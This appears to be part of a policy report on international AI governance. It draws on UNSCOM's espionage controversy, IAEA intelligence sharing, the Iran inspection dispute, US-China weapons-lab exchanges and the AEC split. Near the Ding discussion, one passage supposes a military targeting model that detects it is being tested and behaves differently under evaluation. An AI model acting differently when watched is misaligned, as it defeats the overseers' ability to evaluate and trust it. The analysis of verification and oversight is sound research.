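The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British forces bombed it. Press reports of spying followed within weeks. The most damaging, which Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, appeared in *The Washington Post* on 2 March 1999. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. The newspaper reported that they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM had not known about the antennas, and the messages were unrelated to its search for banned weapons.

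Some of the allegations about UNSCOM are much better supported than others:

| Allegation | Who made or confirmed it | What others said |
|---|---|---|
| American equipment intercepted coded radio messages from Iraqi security services | The Clinton administration confirmed it | US officials said they spied only to help inspectors, but conceded that recordings could help track Saddam's guards and identify bombing targets |
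| Technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment | Unnamed US officials, in *The Washington Post* | The White House and State Department would not comment directly. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan denied knowing of such an operation |
| Nine CIA covert operatives joined an inspection in June 1996, while Washington was backing a coup | Ritter | Ritter says they did UNSCOM's work, and has no direct evidence that they did anything else |
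| The inspectors were simply CIA agents | Saddam Hussein's government | US officials denied misusing UNSCOM |

Ritter is a useful witness but not a neutral one. The FBI had investigated him for espionage over his work with Israel, which he says the US government had approved. He came to suspect that Americans were using UNSCOM as cover for intelligence work that Ekeus had not authorised. He raised this with Ekeus's deputy, Charles Duelfer, also an American, who he says warned him to stop looking into it. Ritter wrote Duelfer a memo but never told Ekeus, because he considered himself an American first. He accepts that his suspicion may have been wrong.

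Iraq had already ended the inspections by refusing to let the inspectors back, but the revelations made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Ritter also blames Iraq's obstruction, a Security Council that would not enforce its own resolutions, and an American policy of keeping sanctions until Saddam fell. A UN panel reported on 27 March 1999 that inspections were still necessary and should be, if anything, more intrusive, but it recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so even people close to the inspections saw a need for change.

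In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The new body had less independence, and the Council had a larger role in managing it. The Washington Institute thought the emphasis had shifted from controlling Iraq to supervising the inspectors' chairman. It also reported that some Council members were trying to placate Iraq by pressing the chairman, Hans Blix, not to use experienced arms control professionals.

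An AI inspectorate would struggle to follow the panel's advice about staff, because few experts work outside the companies and governments with an interest in the result. Borrowing experts from those companies and governments would bring back the problem of divided loyalty.

### When inspection helps an enemy

Investigators later established that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq kept obstructing inspectors because inspections thorough enough to clear Saddam would also have helped his enemies, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off.

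Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection had to include them. But he also lived in them, and inspectors would see how his guards protected him. The organisation that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where inspectors could learn about his security. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

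Coe and Vaynman also work out how much inspection a state can safely accept. Their condition can be simplified to:

*W*(*τ*) + *R* ≤ *V*

*τ* is again the chance that monitoring catches a failed attempt to arm. *W* is the value the inspecting side could expect from a conflict if it used what it learned from monitoring, so it rises with *τ*. *R* is the value the inspected side could expect from expelling the inspectors and arming openly. *V* is the total value of keeping the peace. If *W* + *R* exceeds *V*, no division of the benefits of peace can keep both sides in the deal.

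Suppose that *V* is 100, *R* is 45, and *W* is 40 + 30*τ*. The deal is safe if *τ* is at most 0.5. If deterring cheating requires *τ* to be at least 0.4, a deal is possible at any *τ* from 0.4 to 0.5.

Now suppose an intelligence service joins the inspections and learns twice as much of military use from them, so that *W* becomes 40 + 60*τ*. The highest safe level falls to 0.25, and no deal is possible, even if the inspectors visit the same buildings and write the same reports as before. An inspected state that wrongly suspected infiltration would make the same calculation and also refuse.

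If inspections revealed nothing of military use, some level of monitoring would make a deal possible however tempting it was to cheat. In principle, a neutral inspectorate could keep military information private by telling each side only whether the other was complying. In practice, this may fail because a state may fear that its adversary has infiltrated the inspectorate. Coe and Vaynman give UNSCOM as an example.

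The inspectors also failed to convince the government that had helped them so much. *Wilful Blindness or Blissful Ignorance?* argues that the IAEA had destroyed Iraq's nuclear capability by 1992, but that the CIA kept focusing on the small amount that remained unknown. The chapter attributes this mainly to Washington's political commitment to removing Saddam. Better protection of secrets would not have solved that problem.

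### Why governments still share intelligence

Inspectors kept using intelligence despite UNSCOM's experience. In 2012 the Carnegie Endowment observed that since the early 1990s the IAEA had relied less on its own inspections alone and more on information from others, most but not all of it public. Carnegie warned that handling this information carelessly could seriously damage the agency's credibility. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and inspectorates but considers it critical to effective verification.

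In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain when governments risk revealing intelligence. They start with a state that knows another has broken a rule. Revealing the violation may bring political gains, which they call incrimination benefits, such as international pressure on the violator. But it may also expose the state's intelligence methods. If the violator then adapts, the state that revealed the violation suffers what they call adaptation costs. A state faces a disclosure dilemma when both the benefits and the costs are substantial.

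In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries to act, but kept quiet. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, by contrast, the United States published its evidence of Soviet missiles. This helped build support for President Kennedy, but the CIA's director later concluded that the disclosures had harmed American intelligence collection.

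States have also had to choose between protecting sensitive information and using it to support a case outside weapons control. In the mid-1990s the United States funded a war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia but refused to share intelligence linking leaders to atrocities. In 1998 Canada withheld commercial information that might have helped it answer Brazil's complaint about aircraft subsidies.

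Carnegie and Carson think an international body can ease the dilemma by analysing secret intelligence and acting on it without releasing it widely. For example, a government would stay silent if publishing some intelligence would bring it benefits of 6 and harm of 10. Giving the same intelligence to an inspectorate might bring benefits of only 4, because fewer people would see it, but the harm of 10 would occur only if it leaked. The government would then gain on average as long as the chance of a leak was below 40%. Sharing some secrets does little harm in any case, for example when the target already knows about the source or can't afford to adapt.

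*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) tests this on the IAEA with new data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of nuclear proliferation. As the agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it, and there were fewer undeclared nuclear facilities.

The increase in sharing is more direct evidence of trust than the fall in undeclared facilities. Governments were also strengthening the IAEA's inspection powers in the 1990s, which could have reduced undeclared facilities even without better protection for intelligence. And discovering how much Iraq had hidden could have made governments more willing both to share intelligence and to pay for security.

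The finding also concerns only the governments that supply intelligence. UNSCOM never lacked such governments, yet its inspections collapsed. A state under suspicion may be unable to examine the evidence against it, because the inspectorate is protecting the source, and may fear that its own data will reach the accuser in return. Carnegie and Carson add that because governments choose which secrets to disclose, those with good intelligence services gain a subtle influence over the body. If most tips come from a few allies, inspectors will probably spend more time on those allies' rivals, even if every tip is accurate.

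### Iran and the IAEA since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Later that month Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran has since allowed some visits to undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power reactor, but none to the bombed ones. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 damaged more nuclear facilities.

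Iran has objected to inspections on grounds of safety, politics and confidentiality. In August 2026 its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until a procedure for wartime inspections was approved, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The American ambassador said safeguards obligations were not optional. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access impossible. Iran's president offered to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. In October the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to allow access, according to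 Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

The dispute over intelligence sharpened in November, when Eslami accused Grossi of becoming an enemy and passing information to Iran's other enemies. Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026) gives no evidence for the charge and notes that the agency did not immediately respond. Iran also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep such information from being "disclosed, misused or exploited". The IAEA replied that it could resume inspections at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider gradual technical steps. It called its lack of information about Iran's nuclear material a proliferation concern.

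These exchanges come from a confidential IAEA report. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) appeared on the day the agency circulated the report to its members. Any member government could have shown it to a journalist, so the timing doesn't support Eslami's accusation against Grossi. It does show that a rule binding the agency's staff can't keep information secret once governments have it.

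*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Najafi replied the same day that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Iran has an obvious motive to keep inspectors away, since the IAEA can't verify what has happened to Iran's stockpile of nearly weapons-grade uranium. The accusation of spying remains unproven, but inspections can create a security risk even if no inspector is a spy. A report on which equipment survived an air strike also shows the attackers what they missed, and the United States sits on the Board that receives such reports. Coe and Vaynman described a similar risk before these wars. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed comprehensive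 monitoring of Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants but not of certain military bases, where inspections might have given the United States targets for a future war.

The Board's vote suggests that many governments still accept the IAEA's technical findings. Russia and China objected mainly to how the Board used those findings, and warned against politicising a technical matter. The inspectors may therefore keep the confidence of most members but lose access to the country where they need it most.

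### What an AI body would receive

Suppose an AI body received model weights, incident reports and evaluation results from rival states, as well as tips from their intelligence services. Its researchers would need much less of this than its inspectors:

| Material | What researchers need | What only inspectors need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Open or civilian models to study | Supervised access to a military model covered by a treaty |
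| Incident reports | The kind of failure, its likely cause and any fix | The date, place, unit and weapon involved |
| Evaluation results | Scores and errors across many models, with owners' names removed | The result for an identified model, to compare with a treaty limit |
| Intelligence tips | Nothing | Where to look, and how reliable the source is |

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the most dangerous item to collect, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A leaked address of an enrichment plant may help an enemy bomb it, but doesn't give the enemy any uranium. Leaked weights would give a rival the model itself, and the owner could never get every copy back.

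Inspectors might not need to take away a copy of a model's weights. They could test the model on the owner's computers, under supervision, and leave with the results and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprint matched at the next visit, they could confirm that the file was the same. They would still need some way to check that weapons in the field were using that file.

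Researchers who study the inner workings of models need weights, but they can get them from open models or from companies that agree to share. Adapting a model for war might create faults that civilian models don't have, and researchers without access to military models couldn't study those faults.

Incident reports are harder to divide. If a hospital's model misread an instruction, the cause is probably safe to publish. But suppose a targeting model mistakes a particular heat pattern for a tank. An enemy could use that fact to fool the weapon, even if the report left out where and when the mistake happened. Carnegie and Carson likewise consider removing sensitive details a poor solution to disclosure dilemmas. Researchers might instead get a general warning about unreliable heat sensors, while inspectors kept the exact pattern.

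Removing names from evaluation results works best when many states take part. If 30 states each submitted a model, a score without a name would reveal little about its owner, but if only China and the United States did, each would recognise its own score and know that the other was its rival's. In that case, researchers could receive only pooled results or results from civilian models.

The body would also need equipment that every side trusted. UNSCOM's cameras had a legitimate purpose, but the system that sent their pictures to Baghdad reportedly came with hidden antennas. The AI equivalent could be monitoring software or a chip that one country supplied and inspectors installed in another's data centre. The inspected state could ask for ten identical devices, choose three at random to take apart, and install some of the rest. If its engineers could recognise tampering, they would be certain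 to catch a supplier who had tampered with all ten devices, but would have only a 30% chance of catching one who had tampered with a single device.

Engineers could check software more thoroughly by reading the code and confirming that every installed copy matched it. But a state that wanted to cheat could study the same code to learn what the monitoring would miss.

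## Do exchanges between rival scientists survive next to weapons diplomacy?

Scientists from rival weapons programmes have sometimes met to make each other's nuclear arsenals safer, on easier terms than inspectors, who openly come to check on a rival. Strictly separating civilian science from military matters would have prevented most of these meetings, because only weapons scientists could do the work. But weapons politics also ended some of the exchanges, in one case within five years.

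### Code locks and tacit knowledge

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States shares nuclear safety technology with other nuclear powers. It has a selfish reason to share, since it could be the target of a rival's missile launched by accident or by a rogue officer.

The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The first ones, in the early 1960s, were fairly simple. Foreign engineers who knew what such a lock did could design their own, so American officials could share the idea without showing anyone a warhead. Engineers later built the locks much deeper into the weapon so that tampering would disable it, and it is hard to explain how to do that without discussing how the warhead fires.

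Ding argues that complex safety devices depend on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together. One-point safety, for example, means that a warhead's high explosive can go off at any single point, say in a plane crash, without causing a significant nuclear explosion. This depends on the whole design, so a helper can't supply it as a separate part. The recipient has to describe its warhead to get useful advice, and the helper may reveal how its own weapons work by giving it. Scientists who have met regularly are better at judging what a colleague is really asking and when to stop talking.

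So Ding expects a state to share simple safety devices without much contact, but to share complex ones only if its weapons scientists already work with the other side's. He compares four cases:

| Possible recipient | Period | What the United States did | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Shared | The lock was simple enough to pass on as an idea |
| China | 1990–99 | Withheld | Too little cooperation between weapons scientists |
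| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Withheld | Too little cooperation between weapons scientists |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Shared | The two countries' weapons laboratories worked together regularly |

If Ding is right, strict separation has a drawback that its supporters rarely consider. AI researchers could still publish a test for whether a model behaves differently under evaluation, and a rival's army could download it. But that army might need help to use the test on a targeting model, for example in working out which details of a trial had revealed to the model that it was being tested. If a charter kept safety researchers away from everyone in defence, those best able to help would never have met the army's staff.

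RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the code locks, that early contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. It also warns that helping to make Chinese AI safer might make it more capable, and suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation. It's hard to follow both pieces of advice, because experts who only discuss reporting procedures may not develop the working relationships that Ding thinks complex technology requires.

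### How much four cases can show

Only three of the four cases involve complex technology, and the United States shared it in just one, Russia, where contact was closest. If Washington had picked one of the three countries at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of picking Russia. The pattern is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the theory depends on showing that lack of contact held officials back.

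For China, there is evidence of other reasons for the refusal. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's Lop Nur test site in 1982 and brought home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. In the 1990s, most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. These worries would have led officials to restrict both contact and sharing, so the lack of contact may have resulted from distrust as much as it caused the refusal.

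Russia was also a very different partner from China. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons laboratories were short of money and its nuclear material was at risk, so the United States had an urgent reason to help. Hecker first visited the laboratories in 1992, and the cooperation that followed covered both basic science and the security of nuclear material. He found that joint research in basic science could lead to work on more sensitive subjects. The two sides also met as equals, since the Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054. China had carried out about 45 and had more to learn from an exchange.

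The cases better support the narrower claim that complex safety technology probably doesn't move between rivals without close contact, but that politicians can still refuse to share it when the contact exists.

### Coming as a scientist or as an official

American contact with China's weapons scientists began through Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who had quiet ties to the Chinese bomb programme. Yang visited Los Alamos with a scientific delegation in 1978 and spent the next sixteen years arranging visits in both directions. Yanliang Pan writes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that Americans eventually saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities.

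These visits were never purely scientific. Five Americans went to Lop Nur in June 1990. Hecker writes that the Chinese knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists from Los Alamos; the other three were associated with intelligence analysis. Agnew had already taken rock samples from the site back to Los Alamos, with his hosts' permission. Pan explains that the United States later used what its visitors had learned about the tunnels' geology and depth to estimate the power of Chinese tests more precisely. Both sides still thought the visits worth having.

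In May 1994, Yang handed the relationship over to Hu Side, the new head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Yang advised Hecker by fax that there should be "no mixing" of the roles of scientist and official. Hecker could deal with Hu and the academy directly if he came as a scientist, but he would have to contact the military commission in charge of the programme if he came as an official.

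This internal wall was unusual because it separated people by the role in which they came. The same two bomb designers could discuss the physics of shock waves as scientists without their governments negotiating anything. Hecker later learned that the academy's director could approve foreign visits and scientific collaborations himself, as long as they complied with Chinese law, but needed permission from higher authorities if foreign officials were involved. The arrangement worked only while both governments respected it. Hecker ran a US government laboratory and reported on his trips to the Energy Department, so an American official could easily have disputed that he was there as a scientist.

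Hecker took four colleagues to the academy that October. Their hosts proposed eight subjects for joint work, including laser fusion, computational physics, shock waves and safeguards on nuclear material. Hecker recommended starting with basic research, the conversion of defence work to civilian use, non-proliferation and the safety of nuclear weapons. Safety was a concern because his team had concluded that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and relied on careful handling to prevent accidents.

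The visitors found the Chinese scientists candid, but their candour had limits. On 7 October, around the time of the visit, the academy tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur, and Hecker learned of it only later. A recent history by Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, describes how this test demonstrated the principles behind a new generation of warheads. The Chinese had told their guests that they needed a few more tests to improve safety. That was at least partly true, since they claimed to have demonstrated a less accident-prone explosive in July 1996. But the same series of tests also made the warheads smaller and lighter, so an American who helped make those designs safer could hardly have avoided helping with these other changes.

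### An agenda that officials could accept

The State Department authorised a lab-to-lab exchange with China in July 1994, and Washington then took close control of it through an interagency group with members from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the arms control agency and the White House. According to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critique of the later espionage investigation, the group approved every topic in advance, counterintelligence staff watched throughout, and the US embassy in Beijing had to approve all activities. Only two people at each of the three American weapons laboratories ran the programme.

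The State Department confined the early work to non-proliferation and safeguards. The Energy Department brought in other laboratories with safeguards experience, and China brought in its civilian Institute of Atomic Energy. Hecker complains that the Americans therefore lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons scientists, and that nobody could follow up on the research they had discussed in October. He hoped that success in the permitted subjects would let them return to the others.

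Hu later told Hecker that only about 100 of the Chinese academy's 20,000 employees worked on the approved subjects, protecting and accounting for nuclear material. Most of its weapons scientists therefore had no professional reason to take part. Yang had advised keeping scientists and officials apart, but American officials now decided what the scientists could discuss.

Even so, the exchange produced joint technical work. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week at the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing showing Chinese officials and people from the nuclear industry a complete system for protecting nuclear material. They also wrote a bilingual primer on the subject. By late 1998 the organisers had identified further projects, including seismic monitoring of the nuclear test ban and preliminary talks on an on-site inspection exercise.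 Those projects would have combined scientific exchange with arms control, much as supporters of a joint AI institution hope to do.

### The Cox Report

In the same month as the Beijing demonstration, the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether China had obtained missile technology from American satellite companies. In October 1998 the committee began investigating the nuclear weapons laboratories as well. It finished a classified report in January 1999 and released a public version in May.

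The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on intercontinental missiles, and had saved itself years of work. Its main evidence was a secret Chinese document that an informant had brought to the CIA in 1995. The document contained design information on the W-88, the most advanced American warhead. The committee also thought China's 45 nuclear tests were too few for it to have developed modern warheads on its own.

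The committee blamed scientific exchanges directly. In its account, Chinese scientists would show that they already knew something about American work and then ask for help with a shared problem. One American scientist on a lab-to-lab visit was pressed to solve a problem related to nuclear weapons. The scientist offered an analogy, and saw at once that the hosts had understood it and that it had revealed too much. The committee published no more details, so outsiders can't judge how much damage this did. But the story is plausible, and it is awkward for Ding's argument because the close conversation that passes on tacit knowledge about safety can pass on tacit knowledge about weapons just as well.

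In their own assessment, released in April 1999, the intelligence agencies confirmed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2000). President Clinton said that month that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in the previous 15 years. The two statements are compatible because Clinton was referring to weapons already in service. The Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* includes a finding in the committee's favour, that by the late 1970s China had begun an ambitious effort to collect American nuclear weapons technology, with the national laboratories among its targets. Scientific visits to those laboratories were growing at the same time.

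An independent panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it, according to *The Intelligence Community's Damage Assessment*. Hecker reports two further judgements from this review: that China had more likely used American information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads, and that the government should assess the laboratories' foreign contacts separately, keeping in mind their value for weapons safety and non-proliferation.

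John Spratt, a member of the Cox committee, called it "a reach" to claim that stolen secrets had put China's design information on a par with America's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* also includes criticism from inside the committee that, because of its haste, its report contained statements that would not stand scrutiny.

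Johnston and colleagues found no evidence that the lab-to-lab programme had helped China's weapons work, and wrote that none of its discussions came close to doing so. They had a stake in that conclusion, since one of them handled Chinese affairs at Livermore and their editor had once directed the lab. But the informant's document reached the CIA in 1995, before the programme's first workshop, so the programme's joint work can't have been its source, though earlier and looser contacts could have been. The committee's critics had a weaker answer to its complaint that the government had never properly weighed the risks of exchanges against their benefits.

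Hecker writes that nobody has ever proved the sensational accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. That is fair in the case of the W-88 warhead. The FBI's main suspect, a Los Alamos scientist named Wen Ho Lee, spent months in solitary confinement, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. But in 1997 another scientist, Peter Lee, pleaded guilty to passing classified information about laser fusion to Chinese scientists in 1985, while he was working at Los Alamos. US officials had largely declassified the field by the time of his plea.

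Hecker's defence of the exchanges could worry a sceptic more than any stolen weapon design. He thinks the Chinese mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories trained scientists and did research, because a particular design soon goes out of date. The academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines, and by the end of 2021 its graduate school had 1,266 students. If he's right, China may have gained something of great military value from visits that broke no rules. An AI laboratory that hosts foreign safety researchers would also show them how it trains staff and organises its experiments, whatever else it kept secret.

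### The letter that nobody would sign

China broke off the exchanges. In February 1999, its agencies told the Americans that work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. They postponed visits, withdrew from a meeting at an American laboratory and later cancelled other activities, according to Johnston and colleagues. By Hecker's account, China then cut off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, while American agencies and members of Congress also strongly discouraged contact.

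By 2004 relations between the two governments had improved, and Hu Side told Hecker that he wanted to resume technical cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons development, insisted that the Energy Department first state in a letter that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get other officials to agree to "legal" but, after the Cox Report, not to "beneficial". He tried several times in 2005 and 2006 and then gave up.

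The general had a personal reason for insisting. Many people in China had believed the Cox Report and concluded that the heroes of their nuclear programme had copied American work. Hu said the report had hurt him and Qian. Barack Obama said in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration didn't put the two conditions in writing either. Both weapons establishments had scientists who wanted to work together and a list of things to work on, but neither government could agree to sign the other's account of the past.

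Hecker concludes from Russian publications and conversations with officials on both sides that Chinese and Russian weapons institutes have also cooperated since the early 1990s, mainly on science relevant to nuclear weapons. In June 2020 the academy's president wrote to two Russian institutes about their long and continuing cooperation. Exchanges between weapons laboratories can evidently last when their governments are on good terms. China still had Russia as a partner after the US-Chinese exchange was broken off, but the United States lost one of its few ways of learning about China's programme. Hecker advocates the exchanges, and nobody can know how much faster China might have progressed with American help as well.

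### A civilian institute that came under suspicion

One way to try to avoid these troubles is to keep weapons scientists out altogether, as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, near Vienna, did from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union led its founding in 1972, after years of talks, so that scientists from East and West could work together on problems such as energy and the environment. It did no secret research, and its members were scientific organisations rather than governments.

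The institute's civilian status didn't protect its American funding. In the early 1980s, allegations of Soviet spying there coincided with a harder American policy towards the Soviet Union, and the Reagan administration stopped paying for US membership. The National Academy of Sciences gave up the American seat. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took it over with private money, and the institute carried on.

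The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, an opinion article, proposes this institute as the model for a jointly funded AI safety institute. It argues that such cooperation would need little trust because most alignment research is already public. It also claims that espionage never became a major problem at the institute because none of its research was secret, but it gives no evidence for this. Even if the claim is true, suspicion was enough to end the government's support. Open research leaves a spy little to steal, but an intelligence officer may still want a job at such an institute as cover or to meet foreigners who know secrets from elsewhere.

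The institute was easier to rescue because its members were scientific academies. When one American academy left, another could take its place, because neither needed a security clearance or a government's data. No university or foundation could have replaced Los Alamos in the exchange with China. A civilian AI institute could protect itself the same way by giving membership to scientific academies and letting them raise private money. But it would have no access to military models, so it could do little of the complex safety work that Ding has in mind.

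### What ended the exchanges and what outlasted them

None of these exchanges stopped because the scientists ran out of useful work:

| Exchange | What ended or reduced it | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| US and Russian weapons laboratories, from 1992 | The governments ended most joint nuclear security work after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | A few civilian and unofficial contacts |
| US and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–99 | The Cox Report, China's cancellations and the dispute over the letter | Work with civilian institutes, and unofficial meetings |
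| Systems analysis institute, from 1972 | Spying allegations and a change of US policy ended government funding | Membership, through another academy and private money |
| US-China civilian nuclear work, from the 1980s | US restrictions in 2018, over technology theft and military use | Unofficial talks on nuclear security |

An earlier section used hypothetical annual survival chances of 95% for a free-standing research exchange and 80% for one linked to military limits. The two exchanges between weapons laboratories offer a rough comparison. They lasted about 27 years in total, and both ended. If endings come at a constant rate, that implies about a 93% chance of surviving any given year. But with only two endings, the usual margin of error runs from roughly 77% to 99%, so either hypothetical figure could be right. The exchanges are also a poor test of linkage, because neither formally depended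 on a weapons agreement. Both ended over events their participants had no part in.

Civilian nuclear contacts with China recovered much faster than contacts between weapons laboratories. American regulators kept working with their Chinese counterparts after the Cox Report, and in May 2005 Los Alamos led another demonstration of nuclear security technology at the Institute of Atomic Energy. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. The two governments later set up a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, which opened in 2016. Hecker believes China's military sites also benefited, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned, though he admits the Americans had lost the direct contact they needed to be sure.

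Even this civilian work suffered as the governments' rivalry grew. In 2018 the United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. Pan reports that the decision ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor there. American officials feared that China would use civilian technology for naval reactors or to produce material for weapons. They had also found evidence of theft alongside legal cooperation.

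The weapons scientists resumed contact through a university. Hecker joined Stanford in 2005 and was soon meeting Hu Side and his colleagues again. China tightened limits on its scientists' foreign travel after 2013, so most of the meetings took place at Stanford's centre in Beijing. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes the programme that Stanford and Chinese nuclear experts ran from 2014 to 2020. Most of the Chinese analysts came from the institute that does the theoretical work on China's warheads. They worked with American specialists on how to assess the risk of nuclear terrorism, and the Americans brought in experts from Sandia, another weapons laboratory. Private foundations paid for the American side.

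This was close to what Yang Fujia had recommended in 1994. The same people could meet once they came to a university as scholars, and neither government had to declare anything about the past. The workshops were limited to subjects such as terrorism and North Korea's bomb, where both countries wanted to learn about a third party, and did not include the joint work on warhead safety that Hecker had originally wanted.

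The most recent of these contacts took place on 28 and 29 July 2026, when American and Chinese experts met at the training centre outside Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) organised the meeting with a Chinese arms control association and the Chinese state centre that runs the site (NTI, 2026). The group has met several times since 2018, although rivalry has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security. The July agenda included AI for detecting intruders at nuclear sites, the security of new reactor designs, and stronger norms against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. Simon Thorpe, writing for NTI, thinks unofficial dialogue can still lead to agreement even when any diplomatic event may turn into a contest.

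The participants can speak more freely partly because they can't commit anyone to anything. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts, which found that similar talks on nuclear policy had improved each side's understanding of the other but hadn't changed policy lastingly or reduced mistrust much. In July 2026 the experts presented their analyses and identified common goals, whereas in June 1998 their predecessors had built a working system together in the same city.

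## Can one body both support research and restrict it?

Other people's decisions ended the exchanges between American and Chinese weapons scientists. A research institution can also endanger its own scientists' openness if it funds their work and then decides which results are too dangerous to release. The United States has tried both combining and separating such jobs, first in nuclear power and then in research on dangerous viruses.

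### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress established the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and the agency built the country's nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 then allowed commercial nuclear power, as NRC's *History* recounts, and the AEC had to both promote the new industry and regulate its safety. An official who demanded a costly safety system therefore raised the price of reactors that colleagues wanted built.

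Critics called this a conflict of interest. According to EBSCO, many thought the Commission put promotion ahead of regulation and had inadequate rules on reactors, materials production, plant location and the environment.

President Ford signed the law that split the Commission on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the safety of civilian nuclear power, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the rest, including reactor research and nuclear weapons. Both agencies began work on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The split separated the promotion of reactors from their licensing, but left civilian nuclear research in the same agency as weapons work.

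The split gave the United States a regulator that could refuse to license a reactor without hurting its own programme. NRC (2014) argued that the country had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" of the industry, though the NRC is not a neutral judge of its own creation. The split did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, but one accident is weak evidence against separation, because the new regulator had inherited staff, rules and half-built reactors from the old one.

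Less changed on the weapons side, where the Energy Department went on judging the safety of its own weapons plants. In 1988 Congress created an independent safety board for those plants, but the board could only recommend changes.

### Two bird flu papers

A published result can be dangerous in biology, as it might be in alignment research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biology research, also writes safety rules for its grantees. In 2011 two NIH-funded teams were studying H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. It did not spread easily between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so.

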